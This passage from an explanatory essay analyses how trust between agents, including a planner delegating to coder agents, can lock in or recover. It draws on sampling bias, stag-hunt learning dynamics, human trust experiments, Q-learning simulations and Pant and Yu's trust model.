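Under-trust can lock in whether or not errors surface, but over-trust can lock in only if errors stay hidden, because otherwise a planner that trusts too much keeps seeing failures. Suppose a coder with p = 0.5 meets the planner that starts from Beta(1.2, 0.8). The planner checks the first task. If the coder succeeds, the estimate rises to 2.2/3 = 0.73, which is above 2/3, so the planner accepts the next task unchecked. Because it sees no result, its estimate stays at 0.73 and it accepts every later task unchecked. This happens in half of all runs, and the planner then loses 2.5 per task, compared with 2 for working alone.

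The next table shows where this planner ends up with different coders.

| Coder's success rate | Cheapest option | Errors surface: ends up working alone | Errors hidden: ends up working alone | Errors hidden: ends up accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Accept | 11% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.6 | Check | 67% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Check or work alone | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | Work alone | 100% | 60% | 40% |

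When errors are hidden, the first task determines whether this planner ends up working alone or accepting everything, because either result moves its estimate out of the range in which it checks. With the 0.6 coder, checking would give the lowest loss, 1.8 per task, but the planner stops checking after the first task, and its loss is 2.0 either way. A planner with a firmer starting belief would check more tasks before leaving that range, and might never leave it.

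Denrell's theorem also covers planners that reduce their checks without stopping. Suppose a planner always delegates to a coder that is right half the time, and learns only from the work it checks. It checks two trial tasks, then one more if both were right or ten more if either was wrong. The expected average of its checked results is 0.56 overall and 0.83 after a perfect trial. Checking partners less after a good start makes estimates too high, for the same reason that delegating less after a bad one makes them too low.

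The trap is harder to escape if the planner treats the absence of complaints as success. Suppose it accepts 20 tasks from the 0.5 coder after the first success, hears of no errors, and counts all 20 as successes. Its estimate rises to 22.2/23 = 0.97. If errors then began to surface, it would take 11 failures in a row to bring the estimate back below 2/3. If the planner had left its estimate at 0.73, it would start checking after one failure.

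Even if many errors are discovered, this way of counting can lead the planner to keep trusting the coder too much. If 60% of the 0.5 coder's errors are discovered and the planner counts everything else as a success, it records failures on only 30% of the tasks it accepts. Its estimate can settle near 0.7, and it will keep accepting the work however long the project lasts. To avoid this, the planner would need to know how often errors go unnoticed, which it can't learn from accepted work alone.

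### Evidence from people

Experiments on people support the claim that withholding trust prevents an agent from correcting mistaken beliefs about a partner. In a simplified version of the original trust game, one player can keep $10 or send it to a stranger, who then receives $40 and either splits the money evenly or keeps all of it. *Trust as a personal resource* (Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues) reports that about 75% of strangers split the money, while participants underestimate this share by about 20% to 30%. Senior managers of an international bank played the game in 51 seminars, and in every seminar they underestimated the share by at least 15%.

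The error is large enough to affect decisions. Sending the money pays on average if more than half of strangers split it. At the true rate of 75%, the sender can expect $15 back instead of keeping $10. If the 20% to 30% means percentage points, the typical estimate is between 45% and 55%, close to the break-even rate of 50%.

To test the cause, Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning varied the feedback participants received in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money. One group never learned what the strangers did. A second learned it only about the strangers they had trusted, as usually happens outside the laboratory. A third learned it about every stranger.

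Participants estimated the share of trustworthy strangers before and after the videos. Fetchenhauer and colleagues write that the bias vanished in the group with full feedback, while the other two groups did not notice that their pessimism was wrong. The original paper's abstract states only that full feedback reduced cynicism. Either way, feedback that depended on trust did little to correct people's estimates. Perhaps when participants learned that most of the strangers they trusted were honest, they credited their own judgement of faces and remained just as suspicious of everyone else.

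The participants were already too pessimistic before the first video, so the experiment shows more clearly why pessimism persists than how it starts. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions another explanation, that people underestimate others to avoid harmful mistakes. Both explanations could be true, since caution could produce the low starting estimate and missing feedback could preserve it. The participants also met each stranger only once, so their estimates correspond to the planner's default trust in a new coder. The study doesn't measure how trust in a particular partner develops.

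### When nobody starts out trusting

The same problem can stop a whole group from cooperating. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) models 100 players who play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Before each game, each player can offer to commit to cooperating. The commitment holds only if both offer, and everyone knows when it does. Observers then judge a player good if it kept its commitment and bad if it broke it. If there was no commitment, they ignore what the players do.

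The most successful strategy in Krellner and Han's model offers to commit only to partners it considers good, and cooperates only after a joint commitment. This works if players begin by trusting one another, as all of them do in the simulations. If they all began with distrust instead, and none was willing to commit to a partner it considered bad, no commitments would form, so observers would have nothing to judge and their opinions would never change. Krellner and Han argue this in their supplement from the model's rules, but did not simulate that starting point.

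The trap requires nearly complete distrust. Krellner and Han point out that either random starting opinions or some players that commit to anyone would be enough to get commitments going. In their evolutionary simulations, players occasionally switched to a random strategy, which kept introducing players that would commit to anyone. So cooperation spread even when the cautious players were assumed to have lost all trust in one another, as long as its benefits exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and committing. A team of agents that all run on the same model with the same instructions may lack this source of variety.

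A single player can also fall into the trap if every observer sees it as bad. In a large group, this almost never happens to an honest player, because all the observers would have to misread the same action. But Krellner and Han note that if only two players ever enter commitments, cooperation between them might end for good once either loses trust. With a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one misreads the other is almost 10% in each game they play under a commitment. A planner that works with just one coder is in a similar position, since no third party's opinion can restore its trust in the coder.

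### Would a planner that looks ahead avoid the trap?

The planner in these examples always picks the option with the lowest expected cost for the current task. Arguably, a sensible agent would also consider future tasks. If hundreds remain, testing a coder again after one failure is worth the added expected cost. Economists call the expected improvement in later decisions from such a test the *value of information*. A test has no such value if the planner would make the same choices whatever the result.

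The objection is correct, within limits. Suppose that after each task there is a 10% chance that the project ends, so the planner can expect nine more tasks after the current one. The planner started from Beta(1.2, 0.8) and the coder has failed once, so the planner now estimates the coder's chance of success at 0.40. Delegating and checking has an expected cost of 2.2, which is 0.2 more than working alone. If the coder succeeds, the estimate rises to 0.55 and the expected cost falls to 1.9, which saves 0.1 on each later task compared with working alone. The expected saving is at least 0.4 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.36. This is more than the extra 0.2, so the planner should give the coder a second chance.

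If the coder fails again, the estimate falls to 0.30, and a third attempt costs 0.4 more than working alone. A success would only raise the estimate to 0.44, so a fourth attempt would also lose money on average. Suppose the planner learned the coder's exact success rate for free after paying for the third and fourth attempts. The expected later savings, minus the extra cost of the fourth attempt, would still be at most 0.36, which is less than the 0.4 extra cost of the third. The planner should therefore stop after two opening failures. A coder with a 0.9 success rate fails its first two tasks in 1% of runs, so looking ahead cuts the risk of dropping it at the start from 10% to 1%.

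If more tasks were likely to remain, the planner should tolerate more failures. But each failure makes it less likely that the coder is good enough to justify another attempt, and the extra loss the planner should expect from an attempt rises towards 1. As long as the planner gives later tasks less weight, there is some number of opening failures after which it should stop, and a good coder can always be unlucky enough to reach that number.

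Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Rothschild (1974) studied a seller that doesn't know how demand depends on price and learns from its own sales, in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts his finding that a seller with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even if it follows the best possible policy. Andrew McLennan found the same in 1984 for a seller that can charge any price in a range. In his model, it matters that the seller values later profits less than current ones.

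Harrison and colleagues also give an example that resembles accepting work whose errors stay hidden. A seller knows that the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so the seller can't learn which is correct from sales at that price. If it thinks the second formula is correct with probability 2/3, it maximises its expected revenue from the next customer by charging 1. The result doesn't change its estimate, so it keeps charging 1. Its average revenue is 0.50 per customer, although the best price would bring in 0.54 under the first formula or 0.53 under the second.

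Stopping can still be the right policy for the planner. If Beta(1.2, 0.8) accurately describes the coders it might meet, only about 18% of those that fail their first two tasks have a success rate above one half. A planner that kept testing all of them would lose more on the bad coders than it gained on the good ones. It does lose something by dropping the 0.9 coder, but it could not have identified that coder without risking more failed tasks. Lock-in does more harm when the starting belief is wrong, for example because a stereotype came from coders unlike this one. The planner uses that same belief to calculate what another attempt is worth, so a planner that is too pessimistic also underestimates what it could learn.

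Language-model agents may not make this calculation. They would need at least a rough idea of how many tasks remain, and some models buy checks that don't help them. Harrison and colleagues found that a seller doesn't need the exact optimum. They studied two simple changes to the short-sighted policy that keep the seller away from prices that would teach it nothing about demand. With either change, the seller's total expected loss, compared with a seller that knows the true demand, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. A planner can do the equivalent by continuing to make some choices that let it observe the coder's work, such as randomly auditing work it would otherwise accept and occasionally giving a trial task to a coder it has stopped using.

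## How two adapting agents settle into lasting trust or distrust

In the examples so far, the coder succeeded equally often however the planner treated it, but many partners change their behavior in response to how they are treated. If one agent expects the other to skip a joint task, it puts its own effort elsewhere. The other then learns to expect this and does the same. A low starting estimate can therefore be self-fulfilling, even if each agent always sees what the other does.

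Economists study this with the *stag hunt*, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Suppose that in every round, two coding agents each choose whether to cooperate by building on a shared library or defect by writing separate code. If both cooperate, each gains 4. An agent that cooperates alone gains 0, because the other agent never writes its half of the library. An agent that defects gains 3 whatever the other does.

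Let x be an agent's trust estimate, the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating. Cooperating yields 4 if the partner also cooperates and 0 if not, so its expected payoff is 4x. Defecting always yields 3, so the agent cooperates when 4x ≥ 3, or x ≥ 3/4.

An agent whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent can gain by exploiting the other. If both cooperate, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both defect, because an agent that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 3. The agents have no conflict of interest, so any distrust between them comes from what they expect of each other.

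### Two starts that differ by 0.05

In this example, agents A and B both update their trust by exponential smoothing with a learning rate of 0.1, counting the partner's cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. A's trust starts at 0.95 in both runs, while B's starts at 0.70 in one and 0.65 in the other. Both runs are deterministic.

| Round | A's estimate | B's estimate (start 0.70) | Choices of A, B | A's estimate | B's estimate (start 0.65) | Choices of A, B |
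|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.700 | Cooperate, defect | 0.950 | 0.650 | Cooperate, defect |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.730 | Cooperate, defect | 0.855 | 0.685 | Cooperate, defect |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.757 | Both cooperate | 0.770 | 0.717 | Cooperate, defect |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.781 | Both cooperate | 0.693 | 0.745 | Both defect |
| 5 | 0.813 | 0.803 | Both cooperate | 0.623 | 0.670 | Both defect |

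At first A cooperates and B defects, so A loses trust while B gains it. The outcome depends on whether B's trust reaches 0.75, the level needed to cooperate, before A's falls below it. If B starts at 0.70, its trust reaches that level in round 3, when A's is still 0.770. Both then cooperate, which raises their trust further, so they keep cooperating. If B starts at 0.65, its trust is only 0.745 by round 4, and A's has dropped to 0.693, so both defect from then on. Over 100 rounds, the pair earns 790 in the first run and 591 in the second, out of a possible 800.

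A very trusting agent can bring a slightly wary partner to lasting trust, but not a much warier one. If A's initial trust is 0.95, B's must be above about 0.691 for the pair to settle into trust. That threshold rises to 0.722 if A starts at 0.85, and to 0.75 if A starts at 0.80.

In the second run, both estimates approach 0. They are accurate, because each partner defects every time, yet the two agents earn a quarter less than they could. More evidence would not help them. An occasional trial task can correct a planner that underrates a good coder, but here a single act of cooperation only raises the partner's estimate from 0 to 0.1. One agent would have to cooperate for 14 rounds to bring the other's estimate above 0.75, giving up a payoff of 3 in each. It would then need another 42 rounds of mutual cooperation, at 4 instead of 3, to recover the 42 it had lost. An agent that considers only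 the current round will never do this.

### When payoffs vary from round to round

Rewards vary between real tasks, and an agent may cooperate on an easy one even if it doubts its partner. *Interpersonal trust* (Meylahn, den Boer and Mandjes, 2024) models this variation to examine whether chance alone could leave one society with high trust and another with low trust. In each round, two agents from a population of N meet at random. Each sees its own payoffs, which are redrawn every round, but not its partner's. It picks the action with the higher expected payoff in that round and sees what its partner did. It then uses exponential smoothing to update its estimate of how the population as a whole behaves, since its next partner may be someone else.

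Write R for an agent's payoff when both cooperate, S when it cooperates alone, T when it defects against a cooperator, and P when both defect. It cooperates if

xR + (1 − x)S ≥ xT + (1 − x)P.

Collecting terms gives x(R − T) ≥ (1 − x)(P − S), so the agent cooperates when x is at least

Z = (P − S) / (R + P − S − T).

In the stag hunt above, R = 4, S = 0 and T = P = 3, so the threshold Z is 3/4. When payoffs vary, Z varies too, and an agent with estimate x cooperates with probability F(x), the chance that Z is at most x. Meylahn and colleagues assume that F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1, and F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1 for every other x. An agent that is certain of its partner's action therefore matches it, while an agent with any doubt may cooperate or defect.

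They prove in three steps that, under mild conditions on F, the whole population will with probability one end up either always cooperating or always defecting.

1. Once all estimates are close to 0, the agents may never cooperate again. Each defection lowers an estimate further, so the chance of cooperation shrinks so fast that the probability of its never happening is above zero. Take two agents with F(x) = x, a learning rate of 0.1 and estimates of 0.05. The chance that neither ever cooperates again is (0.95 × 0.955 × 0.9595 × …)², or about 36%. The same argument works for cooperation when all estimates are close to 1.
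2. From any other state, some finite series of meetings and choices leads to one of these two corners, and that series has a positive probability.
3. Every long enough block of rounds therefore has at least some fixed chance p of leading to a corner for good. The chance of failing in n blocks is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

Two agents can settle into full trust or full distrust even when their estimates move, on average, towards moderate trust. Meylahn and colleagues give the example F(x) = x + 2x(x − 1/2)(x − 1), under which agents with estimates below one half cooperate more often than their partners expect, and agents with estimates above it cooperate less often. On average, the estimates of two such agents move towards one half. They never settle there, because each result moves an estimate of one half by about half the learning rate. Near 0 or 1, the results an agent expects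 barely move its estimate. Eventually a run of luck takes both estimates to 0 or both to 1, where they stay.

### How much the start decides

The theorem doesn't show how much the starting estimates affect the odds of ending in trust. The simulations don't show this either, because Meylahn and colleagues drew the starting estimates at random in every run and reported averages over those draws.

The probability of lasting trust can be calculated exactly when F(x) = x, which means that every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Call the two estimates x and y, and the learning rate α. In one round, x changes on average by α(y − x) and y by α(x − y). These changes cancel, so the expected average of the two estimates stays the same. Since the estimates must end either both near 0 or both near 1, the probability of lasting trust equals their average at the start. A pair that starts at 0.95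 and 0.70 ends in trust in 82.5% of runs, and a pair that starts at 0.95 and 0.65 does so in 80%. With fixed payoffs, the first pair always ended in trust and the second always ended in distrust. With varying payoffs, the probability of trust changes gradually with the starting estimates instead of jumping between 0 and 1, but the effect of the start is permanent in both cases.

For other payoffs, estimates fall on average when F(x) is below x, because agents cooperate less often than their partners expect, and rise on average when F(x) is above x. A slow learner changes its estimate only slightly each round, so good and bad luck largely cancel over many rounds and this drift determines where the estimate ends up.

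| F(x) | Chance of cooperating at estimate 0.25 | At estimate 0.75 | Average drift | Likely end with very slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.50 | 0.87 | Up from everywhere | Trust |
| x | 0.25 | 0.75 | None | Trust with probability equal to the average start |
| x² | 0.06 | 0.56 | Down from everywhere | Distrust |
| x + 2x(x − 1/2)(x − 1) | 0.34 | 0.66 | Towards 1/2 | Either, after a long wait |
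| 3x² − 2x³ | 0.16 | 0.84 | Away from 1/2 | Depends on the start |

Meylahn and colleagues simulated payoffs for which F(x) = xʳ, with r from 0.5 to 2. They conjecture that as the learning rate approaches zero, the population always ends in trust if r is below 1 and in distrust if r is above 1, unless all its starting estimates are exactly 0 or 1. If they are right, very slow learning removes path dependence for all these payoffs except those with r = 1. They have not proved the conjecture because their method works only for corners narrower than a single learning step.

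A calculation shows why the conjecture is plausible. Suppose r = 2, which favours distrust, and two agents start at 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1, the chance that neither ever defects is 13%, so at least that share of pairs ends in trust despite the drift towards distrust. With a learning rate of 0.01, the chance is less than two in a billion. The chance is higher for fast learners because they can become certain of each other before either defects, whereas slow learners stay uncertain long enough for the drift to lead them to distrust.

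But the conjecture covers only payoffs that push estimates the same way from every starting point. In the last row of the table, thresholds cluster around one half, so estimates above one half tend to rise and those below it tend to fall. Slow learning then makes the starting estimates matter more, because chance seldom moves a pair from one side to the other. In the extreme case, the stag hunt with fixed payoffs, the starting estimates determine the outcome completely, even as the learning rate approaches zero. When A starts at 0.95, the dividing line for B's starting estimate moves from 0.691 at a learning rate of 0.1 to 0.683 in that limit.

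In simulations at r = 1, where the drift vanishes, two agents with a learning rate of 0.5 settled in about 100 rounds, and two with a rate of 0.05 took about 5,000. At 0.01, even 10,000 rounds were too few. Faster learning also weakened the effect of the payoffs, so that more pairs ended in trust when r was above 1 and in distrust when it was below. The learning rate mattered less with five agents and hardly at all with ten. Meylahn and colleagues conclude that chance can decide the level of trust in a small group, but that the payoffs largely decide it in a big one. They therefore suspect that differences between countries come more from payoffs than from chance, but a team of four or five agents is small enough for chance to matter.

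### One agent that never changes its behaviour

A single agent that never adapts its behavior can remove the effect of initial trust. In their conclusion, Meylahn and colleagues state that if one agent always cooperates, the rest of the population ends up cooperating with probability one. Because the others keep meeting an agent that cooperates, they can't defect permanently, so cooperation is the only state in which the population can settle. Likewise, one agent that always defects forces everyone else into permanent defection. The researchers suggest that a population with both kinds of agent might swing between trust and distrust.

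The result doesn't establish how long this takes. In a two-agent stag hunt, an agent whose estimate starts at 0 begins to cooperate after 14 rounds with an unconditional cooperator. In a population of 100 where everyone else defects, an agent meets the one cooperator in only about 1% of its games, so its estimate hovers around 0.01 and would reach 0.75 only after an extremely unlikely run of meetings with the cooperator. In Krellner and Han's model, a few players that commit to anyone can also get cooperation started and end general distrust. But their strategy spreads because other players copy successful strategies, while Meylahn's agents learn only from the partners they meet.

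### Learners that value later rounds

All the agents so far choose whatever earns the most in the current round. *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulated agents that also learn the value of later rounds, and found that early distrust can give way to lasting trust. Two agents play the trust game and swap roles every round. The trustor either keeps its 1 unit or hands it over. If it hands the unit over, the amount is tripled, and the trustee returns either half (1.5 units) or nothing.

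The agents use *Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation, where the situation is what the two players did in the previous round. It usually picks the action with the highest score and occasionally picks one at random. After each round, it updates the score of the action it took:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score in the new situation).

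The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. The learning rate α has the same role as in exponential smoothing.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, distrust rises for about the first 100 rounds. Investing pays only if the trustee returns half the money more than two thirds of the time, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, and trustees start out doing so less than half the time. Trustors therefore learn to keep their money. But betrayal earns nothing when no money arrives, so the trustee's score for betrayal falls until returning half scores higher. Trustors then learn to invest after the partner has been willing to return money and to withhold after a betrayal. Trust and repayment then reinforce each other, and the system stabilizes after about a million rounds.

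The recovery depends on agents learning slowly and valuing future rewards highly. With a learning rate of α = 0.9, they overwrite what they have learned almost at once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.1, they give later gains too little weight to support trust. High trust fails to emerge in either case, and it becomes less common as agents make more random choices after learning. Zheng and colleagues also found that trust requires the trustee to return at least a third of the tripled sum, the share at which the trustor breaks even. Trustees seldom learn to repay if they have to give up more than about 80% of that sum.

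Unlike the pair in the stag hunt, this pair doesn't stay in distrust. One reason is that the trustee loses nothing by being willing to return half when no money arrives, so it can switch before the trustor does. In the stag hunt, an agent that tries cooperating alone gives up 3 each time. Another reason is that distrust is much worse for the trustee, which earns nothing, than for the two coding agents, which still get three quarters of the best payoff.

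To speed up learning, Zheng and colleagues made the agents explore very often at first by choosing at random. By their formula, 40% of choices were still random in round 100, when distrust began to decline. When the rates of learning and exploration were constant from the start, trust emerged in the same way but took much longer. An agent that begins with firm habits and rarely experiments may take even longer to develop trust.

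These simulations show that distrust learned early can reverse, but not that the starting point is irrelevant. Every run began with random strategies, so Zheng and colleagues did not compare pairs that started out trusting with pairs that started out distrustful. Their curves average over hundreds of runs, which could hide a minority of pairs that never recovered. Patience and memory also matter beyond the trust game. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report that two Q-learning agents reach high cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under the same two conditions.

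### People on either side of a dividing line

*Adaptive behavior and coordination failure* (Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio, 1997) tested in the laboratory whether people, too, can reach different outcomes after similar starts. Groups repeatedly played a game with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. The researchers used fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player responds to the record of the others' past choices, to calculate a dividing line between starting points. Groups that began on opposite sides of the line should settle in different equilibria.

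As predicted, small differences in the groups' first choices led to different equilibria, and some groups ended up in the worse one after what Van Huyck and colleagues call small historical accidents. This is close to what happens to agents A and B, although the game was not a stag hunt and the players were people.

However, the first choices may not be what causes a group's later ones. A group with many cautious members is likely to start low, and the same caution could keep it low. Caution alone would not explain why groups diverged at the line the learning rule had predicted, but assigning the first choices at random would be a cleaner test. This is easier with software agents because an experimenter can script their opening moves.

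### Whether rare mistakes erase history

In theory, none of these differences can last forever. Real agents sometimes make mistakes, and given enough time, enough mistakes will coincide to push a group from trust into distrust or back again. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that in such a model only some equilibria remain likely in the long run when mistakes are rare, wherever the group began. Economists call these equilibria *stochastically stable*. H. Peyton Young published a similar analysis of conventions in the same year.

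In games with two actions like the stag hunt, the equilibrium that survives is the one whose action has the higher average payoff against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Here defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields an average of 2, so distrust survives, although both agents would be better off with trust. If defecting yielded only 1, trust would survive.

This is compatible with the theorem of Meylahn and colleagues, in which a population can stay in either corner forever, because the two models treat randomness differently. In their model, agents almost stop making unexpected choices once they become nearly certain of one another. In the model with mistakes, even completely trusting agents keep defecting at the same low rate. These mistakes allow every state to eventually lead to every other, so by the ergodic theorem the process has no path dependence in the strict sense.

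How long initial trust or distrust lasts depends partly on how many simultaneous mistakes it takes to end it. Suppose each member of a group cooperates if at least three quarters of the group cooperated in the last round, and does the opposite of what it intended 1% of the time. In a group of 20, six mistakes in the same round are enough to end trust, because they leave only 14 cooperators, while ending distrust takes 15. If mistakes are independent, distrust therefore lasts much longer on average than trust.

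| Group size | Mistakes needed to end trust | Average wait in rounds | Mistakes needed to end distrust | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1,700 | 3 | 250,000 |
| 8 | 3 | 19,000 | 6 | 36 billion |
| 20 | 6 | 29 million | 15 | 7 × 10²⁵ |

At one round a minute, a group of four would lose its trust after about 28 hours on average and take about six months to regain it. A group of 20 would keep its trust for about 55 years, and its distrust for far longer than the age of the universe. In the larger groups, initial trust or distrust would therefore last through any realistic project. The smallest group may lose its initial trust within a week, but initial distrust can easily last longer than the project.

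These waits depend heavily on mistakes being independent. Agents that run on the same model may all misread the same input at once. If such a shared error made everyone defect once in 10,000 rounds on average, a trusting group of 20 would last about 10,000 rounds instead of 29 million. Trust also breaks down sooner if each agent deals with only two neighbours and defects after either of them does. Two adjacent defections can then spread along the chain without a quarter of the group erring at once.

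The prediction that distrust survives also assumes that mistakes are equally common in both states. Suppose the agents in the group of four deliberately try cooperation 20% of the time during distrust, but defect by mistake only 1% of the time during trust. Distrust then lasts about 37 rounds on average and trust still lasts about 1,700, so the group spends about 98% of its time in trust. If both rates were 1%, it would spend less than 1% of its time in trust.

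## Why trust returns slowly after a failure

A partner often needs several successes to regain the trust it lost through one failure, partly because of the arithmetic of updating. Suppose a planner rates its trust in a coder at 0.8 and updates that estimate by exponential smoothing with a learning rate of 0.1. A failure moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 0, lowering it by 0.08. A success at 0.8 moves it a tenth of the way to 1, raising it by only 0.02. The coder therefore needs four successes to make up for one failure, even though the planner gives successes and failures the same weight.

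Under *asymmetric updating*, an agent also gives failures more weight than successes. If the planner uses a learning rate of 0.3 for failures and 0.1 for successes, one failure lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.56, and the coder needs eight successes to bring it back above 0.8.

### When a slow return becomes no return

As long as this planner sees every result, its estimate T hovers around the level where expected gains and losses cancel. For a coder with success rate p, that happens when 0.1p(1 − T) = 0.3(1 − p)T, which gives T = p/(3 − 2p). The planner's estimate averages 0.75 for a 0.9 coder and only 0.57 for a 0.8 coder. Under the costs used earlier, a planner should accept unchecked work from any coder that succeeds more than 67% of the time, but this planner's average estimate exceeds 0.67 only if the coder succeeds more than 86% of the time. It therefore under-trusts good coders,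 whatever its initial estimate was.

Past results can have a permanent effect if the planner stops delegating when its estimate falls below 1/2, because it then gets no more results. Starting from 0.8, the asymmetric planner falls to 0.39 after two failures in a row, while a planner that uses a rate of 0.1 for both successes and failures would take five to fall below 1/2. A coder that succeeds 90% of the time has a 1 in 100 chance of failing its next two tasks and a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing its next five.

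The spacing of the failures matters too. Suppose the asymmetric planner starts with an estimate of 0.8 and the coder fails, succeeds four times, and fails again. The first failure lowers the estimate to 0.56 and the successes raise it to 0.71, but the second failure lowers it to just under 0.50, so the planner stops delegating and may never use the coder again. With five successes between the failures, the estimate falls only to 0.52 and the planner keeps delegating.

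Giving failures more weight than successes can still be right. Suppose half of all coders are good and succeed 95% of the time, while the other half are bad and succeed 50% of the time. A failure is ten times as likely to come from a bad coder as from a good one, but a success is only 1.9 times as likely to come from a good coder as from a bad one. By Bayes' theorem, it takes four successes to outweigh one failure. An agent makes a mistake if it gives failures more weight than the actual mix of partners justifies.

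### A model with lasting damage

In the model from *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025), trust also recovers slowly because an agent remembers violations after its partner has returned to good behaviour. Pant and Yu built the model for companies that cooperate and compete at the same time, but they also propose it for software agents. Each agent keeps two numbers between 0 and 1 for its partner. These are its current trust, T, and reputation damage, R, which starts at 0 for a partner with a clean record.

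In each period, the agent compares what its partner contributed, a, with what it expected, b, and turns the difference into a signal:

s = tanh(a − b).

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the signal between −1 and 1. A contribution one unit above expectations gives 0.76, and one three units above gives 0.995. With Pant and Yu's typical values, trust then changes as follows:

- after cooperation (s > 0), new T = T + 0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R);
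- after a violation (s < 0), new T = T + 0.30 × s × T × (1 + 0.5D).

Here D, also between 0 and 1, is how much the agent depends on the partner. The erosion rate of 0.30 is three times the building rate of 0.10, a ratio that Pant and Yu take from psychological research on how people gain and lose trust. Damage fades by 3% per period, and a violation adds to it:

new R = 0.97R + 0.60 × |s| × (1 − R),

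where the second term applies only after a violation.

Suppose an agent with trust of 0.8 and dependence of 0.5 experiences its first violation, a contribution one unit below expectations. Trust falls by 0.30 × 0.76 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.23, to 0.57, and damage rises from 0 to 0.46. The partner then contributes one unit more than expected. This raises trust by 0.10 × 0.76 × 0.43 × 0.54 = 0.018, less than a twelfth of the loss. If the partner keeps this up, trust returns to 0.8 after 16 cooperative acts.

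The next table adds the parts of the model one at a time to find out how much each contributes to the delay.

| Version of the model | Trust after the violation | Cooperative acts needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates 0.10, no dependence, no damage | 0.74 | 4 |
| Erosion rate raised to 0.30 | 0.62 | 9 |
| Dependence of 0.5 added | 0.57 | 10 |
| Reputation damage added | 0.57 | 16 |

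The higher erosion rate adds five acts and the memory of the violation adds six. Dependence adds only one.

In these equations, several small violations also reduce trust more than one large violation of the same total size, because the signal levels off as violations get larger. Three violations of one unit each take trust from 0.80 to 0.29, while a single violation of three units takes it to 0.50.

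### Whether the damage is permanent

In Pant and Yu's equation, 1 − R slows the rise of trust but does not cap it, although they call it a "trust ceiling" and write that trust cannot exceed it, even with sustained cooperation. In the example, 1 − R is 0.54 just after the violation, while trust is already at 0.57 and still climbing. If the damage never faded, trust would still return to 0.8, after 19 acts instead of 16. Recovery would stop only if R reached 1, which forgetting prevents. Even an endless series of the worst violations leaves R at about 0.95.

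One of the graphs shows a different ceiling, 1 − 0.6R, which does not appear in the equations. This ceiling would also be temporary, because damage halves about every 23 periods. In the example, it would be back above 0.8 after 11 acts, before trust was.

So if a partner cooperates whatever the agent does, a violation has no permanent effect in this model. Trust returns, but more slowly than the agent lost it, which is hysteresis without path dependence. For the effect to be permanent, trust would have to influence how much the two sides cooperate. It does in Pant and Yu's full model, where an agent gains more from matching a generous partner the more it trusts that partner. They argue that low trust can then reduce cooperation, which keeps trust low, so the starting level of trust determines where the pair ends up. The same feedback separated the pairs in the stag hunt, but Pant and Yu give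 only an intuition for it, not a proof.

### How far the tests support the model

Pant and Yu simulated the model under 78,125 settings, using every combination of five values for each of seven parameters. The results are evidence against a permanent ceiling on trust. After a severe violation and 35 periods of cooperation, trust stood at a median of 111% of its earlier level, and it had passed that level in more than three quarters of the settings. It could do so because it was still below 1 before the violation. If damage set a ceiling on recovery, the parameter for how much damage a violation does should have been important, but it had no correlation with recovery. Recovery depended mainly on the rates at which trust builds and erodes. Trust took between 3 and 24 periods to regain half its original level, with a median of 8.

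Some of the other findings only restate the inputs. Pant and Yu report that the ratio of erosion to building has a median of 3.0 across all settings, in line with psychological research. But this ratio is one input divided by the other, and the values they chose for the two inputs have a median ratio of 3. They also report that trust erodes 27% faster in relationships with high dependence than in those with low dependence. This follows directly from the formula, since (1 + 0.5 × 0.8)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.27.

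The simulations also seem to leave out the feedback that could make early trust permanent. The strength of that feedback had zero correlation with each of the four outcomes in Pant and Yu's sensitivity analysis, as one would expect if the simulated partners followed a fixed script.

Pant and Yu then applied the model to the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan, which began in 1999 and went into crisis when its leader, Carlos Ghosn, was arrested in Tokyo in November 2018. In their simulation of 80 quarters, trust rose to nearly 1, fell to 0.15 within four quarters of the arrest, and recovered to only 0.45 over the next six years. They gave this result 49 out of 60 points for its agreement with historical accounts.

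The score is weak evidence that the model is right. Pant and Yu used historical accounts to choose both the parameters and how cooperative each phase was. They awarded 15 points because simulated trust rose in the cooperative phases and fell in the crisis, which the equations guarantee. They awarded another 5 because trust eroded at least 1.5 times as fast as it grew, but they had set the erosion rate at 0.30 and the growth rate at 0.10. Nobody had measured trust between the companies, so the simulated levels couldn't be checked against real figures. Pant and Yu acknowledge that the exercise explains a known history and did not predict one. The equations also allow the alliance to recover. If both companies kept cooperating at the level of the last phase, simulated trust would reach 0.95 in about 11 more years.

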